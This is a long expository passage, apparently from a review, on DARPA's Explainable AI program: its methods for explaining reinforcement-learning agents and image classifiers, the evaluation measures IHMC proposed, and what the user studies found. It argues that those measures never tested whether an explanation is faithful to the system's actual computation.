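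The method also produced an unexpected result in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Its designers had added small "shaping" rewards, for example for staying close to the landing pad, to help the agent learn. Near the ground, the shaping rewards for distance and speed determined the agent's choice of action, and the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. The agent still landed safely, so an engineer who watched only the landings would probably have assumed that it was trying not to crash.

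Reward decomposition only works if the designers can divide the reward into items that mean something to a person, and it has to be part of the training. An agent that learned from the summed reward alone has no separate values to show, and estimating them later would produce a post hoc explanation. Researchers still use the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several projects that combine it with other kinds of explanation, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to a broad class of agents as a tool for the engineers who build them.

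### Search trees and parse graphs

The Oregon State team later built an agent that plans ahead, so that there would be more to explain than a few values. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how it plays a custom game made with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies. At each decision, the agent considers possible purchases, predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and repeats this from the predicted states. This produces a tree of possible futures, and the agent estimates how good the state at the end of each branch is.

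Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of the decision, because the agent reasons by building and comparing its branches. But the tree is far too large to read, so the interface shows only some of the actions. This selection can mislead users, who might never see the branch that ruled out the obvious move. The tree also does not explain the learned functions that produce its predictions and estimates.

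UCLA's team wanted a structure that covers both what the agent perceives and what it plans. According to Gunning and Aha, one part of the system, the performer, carries out tasks and records the scene and its plan in a parse graph. The graph breaks a scene into objects and parts, much as a grammar breaks a sentence into phrases, and links events by time and cause. A second part, the explainer, talks with the user, infers what they want to know, and picks out the relevant piece of the graph.

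The explanations have three levels. When a household robot fills a cup, the first level tells a user how the robot identified the object as a cup, listing its handle, its opening and its place on the table. The second level covers cause and effect, such as what would have happened if the robot had not turned on the tap. The third level covers why filling this cup had higher utility for the robot than the alternatives.

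If the performer does choose its actions from the graph, all three levels describe the agent's own computation. But deep networks supply the features, so the step from pixels to "handle" stays opaque, as it does in the Dallas team's readable models. The explainer also selects what to show based on what it infers about the user, so it could leave out a factor that affected the robot's action but seemed irrelevant to the question.

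### CAMEL

Charles River Analytics ran experiments on finished models. Its method, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), resembles RISE's random masking but removes concepts instead of image patches. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) first applied it to image classifiers, including one that detects pedestrians, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*.

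The researchers train a small extra network to compress the activity in one of the classifier's layers into a set of feature maps, and then to rebuild the activity from those maps. The training favors maps that are smooth and mostly empty, which are easier for people to interpret, as long as the rebuilt activity leads to the same classification. The researchers repeat this for several layers. A program then runs many images through the classifier, blanks out each map with a probability of 0.1, and records what changes further on. From these records it fits a causal model, in which the features of one layer influence those of the next and finally the output. The model gives the effect of setting a feature $x$ on an output $o$:

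$$\text{Effect}(x \to o) = P(o \mid do(x), Z) - P(o \mid Z)$$

$Z$ stands for other known facts about the image that do not depend on the feature, and $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the feature rather than observing it. In the pedestrian detector, a feature that traced a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097, while one that responded to feet had an effect of only 0.0007. Network dissection alone would not have shown that the network recognized feet but hardly used them.

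The numbers come from experiments on the network, but a person names the features by looking at images with similar feature maps. Someone who names a feature "feet" could be wrong if the feature also responds to shadows on the pavement. The causal model reduces each map to a single average and sorts the averages into two groups, so it loses most of the detail about where and how strongly a feature appears.

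The team then trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a board and avoids enemies. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) write in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that the agent seemed to play cleverly, such as when it turned into a side street just before an enemy reached it. They hoped to explain, for example, that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have kept going. But no matter how they changed the game, the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern.

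After much debugging, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues began to suspect the agent rather than their method. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and each time the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met. They called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable" and compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so. A method that only produced plausible stories would have described the agent as dodging enemies, but the experiments showed it had no such strategy.

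The team's next interface for Amidar therefore showed users how far to trust the agent instead of explaining its moves. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) describe it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It plotted the error in the agent's value estimates and how much the current state differed, in the network's own features, from anything in training. It also marked in red any changes to the game that would cut the agent's score below 75% of its usual average. In a test with 18 people, trust was 3.32 out of 5 with the interface and 2.6 without it. The abstract calls this increase significant, but the paper reports that it was not (p = .058). Even a significant increase would have been a doubtful success, because the agent was so brittle.

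For its final study, the team used a small StarCraft II game in which a player could hand one of two groups of marines to an agent. A separate causal model linked facts a player would recognize, such as the number of enemies or the marines' health, to the agent's actions. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues chose such facts because changes to raw pixels can lead to misleading conclusions about what the pixels depict. But many different changes could have altered an action, and the software had to select which to show. The researchers compare this choice to explaining why some flowers died. Both the gardener and the Queen of England failed to water them, yet only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning. Automating that judgment remained an unsolved problem, so even an accurate causal model could yield an unhelpful explanation.

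The researchers had planted faults in these agents. One agent stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. With the explanations, many players worked out such rules and moved their own units to lure enemies away from the area that triggered the fault. Their success is better evidence that the explanations were accurate than a high rating would be, because the researchers knew the true cause in advance. Some participants nevertheless rejected correct explanations as implausible because they thought no human would fail in that way.

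### Tracing a policy to its training data

Carnegie Mellon's team looked for causes in the agent's past. Gunning and Aha report that it improved on influence functions, a way to estimate which training examples most affected a model's output. The direct method would be to delete an example, train the model again and compare the results, but repeating this for every example would take far too long. A traditional influence function estimates the effect of giving an example $z$ slightly more weight:

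$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, $f$ for the output being explained and $L(z)$ for the model's error on the example. The two gradients, $\nabla_\theta$, measure how $f$ and $L(z)$ respond to small changes in those numbers. $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the trained model. For a network with a million internal numbers, $H$ has a trillion entries, so practical versions of the method have to approximate it.

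The answer estimates, from the finished model, what an experiment on the training would have found. It could show an operator that a drone avoids a certain valley mainly because of three simulated crashes there, but not what the crashes had in common or whether the drone had learned to avoid valleys, fog or the color green. The estimate is also less certain for agents than for classifiers, because an agent's own actions determine much of its training data. Without the first crash, the drone might have flown elsewhere and collected different data, but the formula keeps all the other examples fixed.

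The team also generated written descriptions of agents from logs of their behavior. Such a description can be accurate about what an agent did, but the logs do not record the computation that chose its actions, so any reasons in the text would not be drawn from that computation.

### COGLE

The Palo Alto Research Center's system, COGLE (common ground learning and explanation), explained the behavior of simulated drones that deliver supplies in the mountains. The user had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) divides the system's explanations into three kinds. "What" explanations compare what the two drones do on the mission. "Why" explanations refer to each drone's competencies, which the researchers determined by experimenting under altered conditions. "Where" explanations highlight risks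 on a map.

Only the "why" explanations rest on experiments that test a drone's abilities, and they describe what it can do more than how it reached a decision. If one drone repeatedly fails to clear high ridges, the user has a good reason to choose the other, even though nobody knows what happened inside the first drone's network. The map is easier to misread, because a red ridge beside a flight path marks a danger but does not prove that the drone turned because of it.

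COGLE's design also included a cognitive layer, a model of human thinking meant to connect the agent's network to terms people use. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, using a StarCraft II agent rather than a drone. The agent earned a small reward for reaching a green beacon and a large one for reaching an orange beacon, and the game restarted after either. If there was an orange beacon, the agent always headed straight for it, even when the green one was in the way and an expert would have gone around.

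The researchers gave the cognitive model examples of each situation. Each example included the action an expert would take and 256 numbers recording the activity of one layer of the agent's network. For a new situation, the model found the example with the most similar activity and predicted that example's action. It was right 70% of the time overall and almost always when only the green beacon was present, but only 36% of the time when the green beacon blocked the way. In most of those cases, an explanation based on the model's prediction would have described an action the agent did not take.

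Somers and colleagues considered the poor match useful because it suggested that the network did not distinguish blocked paths from clear ones. A separate analysis of the network's activity supported this, finding three groups of situations where an expert would see four. The cognitive model is a separate account that draws on the agent's activity, and its errors can reveal where it no longer fits the agent. But finding those errors requires comparing the model's predictions with the agent's actions, so a user who saw only the explanation would not know that it might be wrong.

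### Written explanations for a driving model

The Berkeley team added written explanations to a model that steers a car. Kim and colleagues presented the system in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). One network, the controller, takes in video from the car and predicts changes in speed and direction, using attention to weight regions of the image. A second network writes a sentence about what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. *Capabilities by Tag*, a page of the online toolkit XAITK, describes the system as an "introspective" explanation model, which in Park and colleagues' terms is more than a justification.

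In the team's earlier system for answering questions about images, the second network could use different evidence from the first. Kim and colleagues linked the second network's attention to the controller's, either by making it use the same attention weights or by training it to use similar ones. This link makes it harder for the second network to explain braking by citing a pedestrian whom the controller ignored. They also built a version without the link, which they called a rationalization.

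The wording still came from people who had watched videos of human drivers and written down reasons for what the cars did. The explanations are therefore generated separately from the controller's decisions, though part of its computation constrains them. Attention weights are uncertain evidence in any case, and they identify a region of the image without showing what in that region the controller responded to. If the controller gives weight to an area that contains both a red light and the brake lights of the car ahead, it may be reacting only to the brake lights. The second network could still output the explanation that the light is red, and a passenger would have no reason to doubt it until the car reached a red light on an empty road.

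## How the program measured a good explanation

DARPA had to decide how to judge explanations like the driving model's, which can satisfy a passenger and still be false. Gunning and Aha conceded that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation helped. The IHMC team supplied the theory of what those experiments should look for. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself as the people who worked on the theory.

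### From explanation to appropriate reliance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes explanation as a series of steps. A user first receives some instruction and forms a mental model, an understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. The system then makes a recommendation and explains it, and the user revises the mental model. A better mental model improves the user's performance on the task. The user also learns when to trust the system, so initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

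With a faithful heat map, the analyst using the tank classifier could go through all of these steps. After seeing the snow highlighted in many photographs, the analyst would search desert photographs by hand and check each winter alert in case it showed an empty snowfield.

Hoffman and colleagues worked from the hypotheses that good, satisfying explanations lead to good mental models, and that good mental models lead to good performance. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), called this chain "deficient" as a psychological model but kept it as a guide to what to measure. People rarely make sense of a complex system in one pass. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that some people tell themselves a story about how the system works and then judge the story by its plausibility. They could become satisfied with a false mental model and stop trying to understand the system.

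### Measures of the model and the explanation

Gunning and Aha list six measures. One of them, model performance, is how accurate the system's outputs are compared with those of the best systems that cannot produce explanations. It does not depend on the quality of the explanations.

Explanation goodness is a judgment of the explanation by itself, before anyone uses it. Researchers who did not build the system read the explanation and answer yes or no to seven statements, such as whether it is "sufficiently detailed", helps them understand how the software works, and lets them know how accurate or reliable the software is. Hoffman and colleagues intended the checklist as an independent check on developers' claims. But one statement is that the explanation is satisfying, so goodness overlaps with user satisfaction more than the checklist's purpose suggests.

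They define user satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Users rate it after working with the system, because an explanation that seems good before use may not meet their needs. The 2018 scale has eight statements, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" and "is useful to my goals". Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The journal version drops the eighth statement, that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the software.

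The evidence that the scale works is thin. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, mostly researchers and engineers, rated nine draft statements as essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues then dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many had found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC later rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < .08). The volunteers probably used the nine-statement draft, because 42.75 is above the 40-point maximum for eight statements.

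The bad explanations in this test were sparse, included irrelevant details and made some false statements. The bad explanation of hurricane forecasting describes a computer that looks up past storms that began in the same place and picks the path they took most often. The good one describes a model that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates how air moves between them. A volunteer could mark down the bad explanation because it was sparse, or because they knew something about weather forecasting. The test therefore could not show whether users would mark down a false explanation, such as the gun barrel heat map, that is clear and detailed and describes a system they do not understand.

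Hoffman and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the scale was valid. In the journal version, they described their tests as small-scale and added that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

### Measures of the user

Gunning and Aha define mental model understanding as the user's understanding of the system, including the ability to predict what it will do in new situations. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven ways to find out what a user understands, such as asking users to think aloud while they work, to look for errors in an explanation, or to predict what the system will do in new cases and give their reasons.

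Researchers can also score a user's own account against an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues divide an expert's explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions (for example, that a magnet sits on the drive shaft), then calculate what share of these appears in the user's account. This method works for cruise control because experts understand it, but there may be no expert account of a deep network. Hoffman and colleagues remark that the expert's text might just as easily be an AI-generated explanation. If researchers used such a text, an analyst who repeated its claim that the classifier relies on gun barrels would get full marks, even if the claim were false. A prediction task avoids this problem because researchers score the user against what the system actually does.

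Hoffman and colleagues advised using more than one method, because the results can disagree. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. In another, operators of a simulated industrial process performed well although their understanding was limited and even incorrect. Explanations can also do harm, for instance by giving users so much detail that they stop asking questions and keep a flawed mental model. The team therefore proposed a curiosity checklist, on which users tick their reasons for requesting an explanation.

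Task performance is how well users do the job the system is meant to help with, such as how many images they categorize correctly in an hour. Researchers can also count how many practice cases a user needs to reach a set standard. Hoffman and colleagues thought this count could put different systems on a "level playing field", which would have been useful because the program's teams worked on separate problems. But they said that perhaps the "most powerful and direct" measure was how easily people can be persuaded to adopt the system. They acknowledged that many users may settle for shallow explanations when deciding whether to adopt it. A high adoption rate could therefore show only that the explanations were plausible.

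Hoffman and colleagues assembled an eight-item trust scale with statements such as "I am wary of the [tool]" and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". The scale measures how much a person trusts the system, but Gunning and Aha's category is *appropriate* trust and reliance. Someone who strongly agrees that a classifier is correct all the time almost certainly trusts it too much. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), by Mueller and other members of the IHMC team, likewise states that an explanation should increase trust only where that trust is justified.

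To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to check, case by case, whether the user followed the system when it was right and rejected its answer when it was wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user follows 78 of the right answers and rejects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, making 83 correct decisions. A second user follows 70 of the right answers and rejects 16 of the wrong ones, making 86 correct decisions. The first user would probably score higher on the trust scale, but the second relies on the system more appropriately.

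The team did not set a pass mark for any of these measures. Hoffman and colleagues used the word "metric" only for a threshold of what is good enough, and wrote that metrics "come from policy". A success rate just under 90% could get a carpal tunnel surgeon into trouble, while a 90% rate would seem extraordinary for a spinal surgeon. Likewise, whoever uses an AI system has to decide how good its explanations must be.

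### Four test conditions

For the program's first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory prepared an evaluation template with IHMC's help. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions. In three, users worked with the explainable system and saw either no explanations, an explanation for every recommendation or action, or partial explanations with some features removed. In the fourth, the control, they worked with a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

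Invented results show what each comparison can reveal:

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Explainable system, no explanations | 70% |
| Explainable system, full explanations | 80% |
| Explainable system, heat maps only | 78% |
| System that cannot explain itself | 75% |

Here the full explanations add ten percentage points, and the heat maps alone add eight. Without explanations, the explainable system scores five points below the control, perhaps because making it explainable reduced its performance. With full explanations it scores five points above the control, so the change was worthwhile for this task.

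None of the four groups receives a convincing but false explanation, such as heat maps taken from an unrelated model. If users did just as well with those maps as with the real ones, the evaluators would learn that the accuracy of the real maps had not helped. The partial condition does not test this, because it removes parts of an explanation without making the rest false.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a related control in a study of 189 people who practiced choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. People given informative explanations did better on a later test than people given empty ones, which only restated known facts, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. The study did not test false explanations.

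### What the measures left out

None of the six measures compares an explanation with the computation that produced the output. The misleading heat map of the gun barrel would do well on every one of them, as long as the evaluators used photographs like those in the training set:

| Measure | What evaluators compare | Likely result for the misleading map |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | The system's labels with the correct labels | High, but low in the desert |
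| Explanation goodness | The explanation with a checklist | High |
| User satisfaction | Nothing; the user gives a rating | High |
| Mental model | The user's predictions with the system's labels | High, but low in the desert |
| Task performance | The user's decisions with the correct decisions | High, but low in the desert |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | The user's reliance with the system's record | High, but low in the desert |

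Gunning and Aha's list of ways to judge an explanation mentions accuracy only under satisfaction, as part of the user's subjective rating. The scale is even further from a test of faithfulness, because its statement about accuracy is that the explanation shows how accurate the *software* is. An explanation could get full marks on this item by correctly reporting that the classifier is right 95% of the time, even if it gave a false reason for every label.

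The IHMC team knew that faithfulness was a possible criterion for a good explanation. Hoffman's October 2019 slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, put "Veridicality or Fidelity" at the top of the criteria found in the literature. The *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page of the program's online toolkit, XAITK, similarly describes good explanations as accurate "with respect to the thing being explained", but none of the checklist's seven items covers this. One likely reason is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raised, that people cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful just by judging it.

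DARPA's 2016 call implied a stricter standard than these measures. DARPA wrote, in a passage quoted in the news site Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), that an analyst "needs to understand why the algorithm has recommended certain activity", and an analyst who is given a false reason does not understand this. Gunning's slides for bidders, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, likewise state that users need to understand the rationale for the system's decisions.

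But the evaluation plan in the same slides doesn't test whether the stated rationale is the real one. It covers users' ratings of clarity and utility, their understanding, performance and trust, with "extra credit" for helping them find and correct errors. The plan also describes an explanation as something that "justifies" the system's output. In Park and colleagues' terms, a justification can cite evidence that the network never used, although Gunning probably meant the word in its everyday sense. DARPA therefore asked for the real reason in its aims but left the teams to check whether users were getting it. Some did, as Petsiuk and colleagues had with their deletion and insertion scores.

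### Prediction as a test of truth

A defender of the program could reply that prediction tests faithfulness indirectly. An analyst who can predict how the classifier will label new photographs has learned something true about its behavior, which persuasive wording alone cannot teach. An analyst who wrongly believes that the classifier responds to gun barrels will expect alerts from the desert and get none, so the failed prediction will expose the error. Many users also need to make such predictions. An operator choosing a drone for a mission mainly wants to know what it will do there.

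Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI describes an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached that conclusion. One of his criteria for a good explanation is whether it helps the user predict the system's answers to other questions. Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarize his talk in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar.

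The reply is good if the test cases can expose false beliefs. In a set of 100 test photographs, for example, 48 might show tanks in snow, 48 neither tanks nor snow, two tanks in a desert and two empty snowfields. If the classifier responds only to snow, an analyst who believes that it responds to gun barrels will still predict 96 of the 100 labels correctly. If the analyst sees only ten of these photographs, chosen at random, there is a 65% chance that none show a desert tank or an empty snowfield, and the analyst will get a perfect score despite the false belief. With 25 photographs of each kind, the same analyst would predict only half of the labels correctly.

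Hoffman and colleagues recommended testing predictions on both typical and unusual cases. This helps if the evaluators know what counts as unusual for the system, but here they would first have to suspect that the snow mattered. The journal version mentions findings that users may need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI system. If revealing cases are rare, users could also settle on a false explanation before seeing one.

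A user may also score well on prediction with little help from the explanation. If a system is right 90% of the time, a user who knows the correct answers can predict 90% of its outputs by assuming it is always right. Evaluators can account for this by counting only the improvement over the condition without explanations. Even an improvement can mislead, since an explanation may reveal the output without giving the real reason for it, as the Berkeley team's sentences could. In the journal version, Hoffman and colleagues themselves questioned the assumption that a user who predicts well must have a good mental model. They added that if users can predict what the AI will do, it is unclear whether they need the AI at all.

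A person can predict a system's behavior perfectly and still be wrong about the reason for it. Suppose two drones fly around a ridge on every test mission. One has learned to avoid a crash there, and the other has learned to avoid enemy radar. An operator who believes both are avoiding a crash will predict every test flight correctly but be wrong about why the second drone goes around. The operator's predictions will fail once the radar is gone and that drone starts flying over the ridge. An engineer who shared the operator's belief would also start in the wrong place when trying to correct the drone's behavior.

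Prediction comes closest to testing the stated reason when evaluators change one thing at a time. Hoffman and colleagues suggested adding questions about what the system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the analyst predicts that painting out the snow will change the label but painting out the gun barrel won't. If both predictions are correct, the analyst is probably right about what the classifier relies on. But to score these answers, the evaluators have to run the classifier on the altered photographs, and they can then use the results to check the heat map directly, without a user.

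Stumpf and colleagues recommend making that direct check first, to establish that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. They treat fidelity, their word for faithfulness, as separate from anything a user understands or feels. They do not think technical checks are enough, and Stumpf complained at the seminar that many researchers never test their explanations on people. DARPA avoided that mistake, but a team could follow its list of measures and still go straight to the user study.

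## What the user studies found

According to Turek, 12,700 people took part in the XAI program's user studies, and researchers guided 1,900 of them through an experiment in person or by video call. The other 10,800, about 85%, worked through one unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

In his 2021 briefing, Turek listed what DARPA had learned. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Interpreting them took mental effort, which could make users perform worse. Results on a given measure could change over time. Letting users give a system advice raised their trust much more than explanations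 alone did.

Turek gave no effect sizes for these takeaways and did not say which studies they came from. The only source he listed beside them is an evaluation report from May 2019, early in the program's second phase. Evidence for them therefore has to come from the teams' papers, which support some takeaways much better than others.

### Trust in a car that takes advice

*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), from Berkeley, describes a driving model that people can advise. The model describes its camera view in a sentence, turns the sentence into a command such as "slow down", and drives by that command. People can teach it rules during training, such as slowing down when the road is wet, or give it advice while it drives. In a simulator, the model failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop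 markings painted on the road. It failed less often when the researchers told it that the light was red or that there was a stop sign.

Twenty people recruited online then rated how much they trusted the system, from 1 to 5. According to the paper's supplement, ten saw only how the car behaved. The other ten also saw heat maps and written explanations, and saw the car before and after it received advice. Explanations raised trust slightly. Kim and colleagues write that advice raised it significantly, but they report no statistical test. DARPA listed this result among the lessons of a program with 12,700 participants, but in this experiment it depends on the ratings of ten people.

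Those ten had also seen the car stop running red lights. A car that drives better deserves more trust, so the higher ratings may have had little to do with the advice itself. To separate the effect of advice from that of better driving, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same improvement for a different reason, such as a software update.

The demonstration is more interesting as evidence about the car than about its passengers. The car behaved differently when the researchers supplied a different sentence, so the sentence influences the driving. In the team's 2018 system, by contrast, a separate network wrote the sentence and the controller never used it.

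The Charles River team's test of its Amidar interface had a similar weakness, because the agent was too brittle to deserve more trust. Questions about trust and satisfaction are nevertheless standard in the field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, cites an earlier survey of researchers' questionnaires. Their main topics were transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust, all of which a user can rate highly while still making worse decisions.

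### What people learned about a game-playing agent

The Oregon State team recruited 124 people at the university to test what users understood (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*). The team excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the participants, 97 had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. Each spent two hours in a lab and received $20.

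In the simple game the researchers built for the study, an agent controls a tank and must attack one of four surrounding objects each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw saliency maps showing what affected the agent's estimates, and a third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected, based on the team's reward decomposition. A fourth group saw both the maps and the bars.

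At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric. People who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = .005, so a gap at least this large would occur in about 1 in 200 experiments if the explanations had no effect). Neither kind alone significantly improved scores over no explanation.

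The reward bars and the maps helped people notice different things. The agent overestimated the penalty for hitting its own allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. This flaw came from SARSA, a learning rule that counts the random moves made during training. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The maps seem to have helped more people notice that the agent changed its behavior when it was about to lose its tank. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen the maps.

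The prediction results were disappointing. In every group, the share of people who predicted correctly varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. The reward bars helped with prediction more than the maps did, but when Dodge and colleagues looked back on the study in 2021, they saw no clear winner among the four conditions. The test was a good one because participants had to predict before they saw the explanation. They could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions, which was often not enough.

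*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a later, more favorable result for reward decomposition, which made people better at judging what agents preferred in both a Pacman game and a highway simulation. Adding a summary of the agent's play did not improve the overall results. So the Oregon State finding that a combination worked best does not hold in general, and designers can't assume that more explanation is better.

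Dodge and colleagues suspected that people had struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own world. They therefore built the StarCraft II agent that plans ahead and tested explanations of it on 22 students. Eleven saw the agent's tree of possible futures, and eleven saw an explanation that covered only the next action. The group that saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the other group made 20. Ten people in the first group made at least one such comment, compared with five in the second. This shows that people used the tree, though comments counted whether or not they were correct.

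A more recent experiment by some of the same researchers shows how an explanation can be both popular and harmful. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) studied 69 people's use of an interface for an agent that plays a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Half saw a redesigned interface that listed the five best options the agent had found for its latest move, with its score for each. More than a third of those users singled out the list as useful.

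Participants made 17 predictions, and the two groups differed noticeably on six. On three of the six, the latest move had not changed the course of the game, so a move from the old list was usually a good guess. On the other three, the latest move had changed it and the list was out of date. People who had seen the list wrongly chose a move from it significantly more often than people who had not. They were using an accurate explanation of the last move to predict the next one.

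The usual method, marking predictions right or wrong, would have missed most of this because it showed a difference on only one of the six. Hamid and colleagues instead took the agent's score for its own move and subtracted its score for the move the user predicted. If the agent scores its own move at 60, a user who predicts a move it scores at 55 is off by 5 and one who predicts a move it scores at 10 is off by 50, whereas right-or-wrong marking treats the two errors as equal.

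### After-action review

After the study with 22 students, Dodge and colleagues concluded that users had to invent a method for understanding the agent while also trying to understand it. The team borrowed a method from the US Army, the after-action review, which the Army has used since the 1970s to go over what happened in an exercise and why.

In the version for AI, a facilitator describes the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the user then says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why it happened, and writes down any lessons. At the end, the user draws lessons from all the decisions. Users predict first so that they think about what the right action would be before they see the agent's.

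Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure with people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI. All participants looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning and could replay the game and see the full explanation of that reasoning, but only one group followed the review procedure.

People who followed the procedure filed 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. They found more of the ten flaws the researchers were looking for, and on average were almost six times as likely to find any particular one. A larger share of their reports were also right, which would be unlikely if answering questions at every step had simply prompted them to report more.

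This is the strongest result in the Oregon State series, and it depends on the explanation being faithful. The agent chooses its actions by searching the tree, so a mistake that a user finds in the tree is a mistake in the agent's reasoning. One student in the earlier study, for example, noticed that the agent had wrongly predicted the number of enemy marines. If the explanation had been convincing but invented, the same careful procedure would have found flaws in the explanation rather than in the agent's reasoning.

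The results show that people can get much more out of the same explanation if they have a method for using it. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations themselves contributed.

### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

Turek also highlighted the Rutgers team's work on chest X-rays, reporting that radiologists could predict the algorithm's behavior better than they could predict a collapsed lung. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* describes the participants as seven radiology residents and one medical student.

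In the first part, each participant saw eight X-rays, four of which the classifier had misread. For each one, participants gave their own diagnosis, studied four training examples with heat maps, looked at the heat map for the X-ray itself, and then predicted the classifier's answer. They predicted six of the eight correctly on average, and nobody scored below five. Someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the classifier agreed would have scored only four, so the participants must have picked up something about the classifier.

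Turek's comparison with the disease is harder to check because the paper doesn't report how many of the participants' own diagnoses were right. It reports only that their ratings on a 100-point scale were about 20 points higher when a lung had collapsed than when it had not. The comparison also favored the classifier, since it had misread half of the X-rays, and these were probably harder than average for people too.

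The heat map made the classifier's label even easier to predict. The classifier estimates the probability that each pixel shows a collapsed lung, then uses those estimates to label the whole image. The heat map displays the same estimates, so it is unusually faithful, but a resident who sees a bright patch can guess that the label is "yes" with little understanding of how the classifier works. Nobody made predictions without the explanations, so how much they helped is unknown.

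In the second part, participants saw the classifier's answer and decided whether they would certify it for similar images. They certified 46 of 64 correct answers (72%) and 25 of 64 wrong ones (39%). The Rutgers researchers call this difference appropriate trust. But participants mainly certified answers they agreed with, and they gave that agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 mistaken cases. Without any explanation, a doctor could also approve the answers that match their own diagnosis. Adding the training examples to the heat map made no reliable difference, and the study had no group without heat maps.

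### Whether people make better decisions

An analyst using a classifier mostly has to decide whether to accept its answer. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Army Research Laboratory, tested whether explanations improve these decisions in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk. A third got no help from AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with explanations. Half of the participants judged whether a person had a high income, a task on which the AI was right about 84% of the time. The other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend, using data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a task on which the AI was right about 69% of the time. The explanations were short rules listing facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's answer, regardless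 of the other facts.

On the income task, people did better with the AI's answer than without it. Those who also saw an explanation did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer (p = .28). On the reoffending task, neither the answers nor the explanations made a significant difference. Explanations did not change how often people followed the AI or how confident they were. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than their AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

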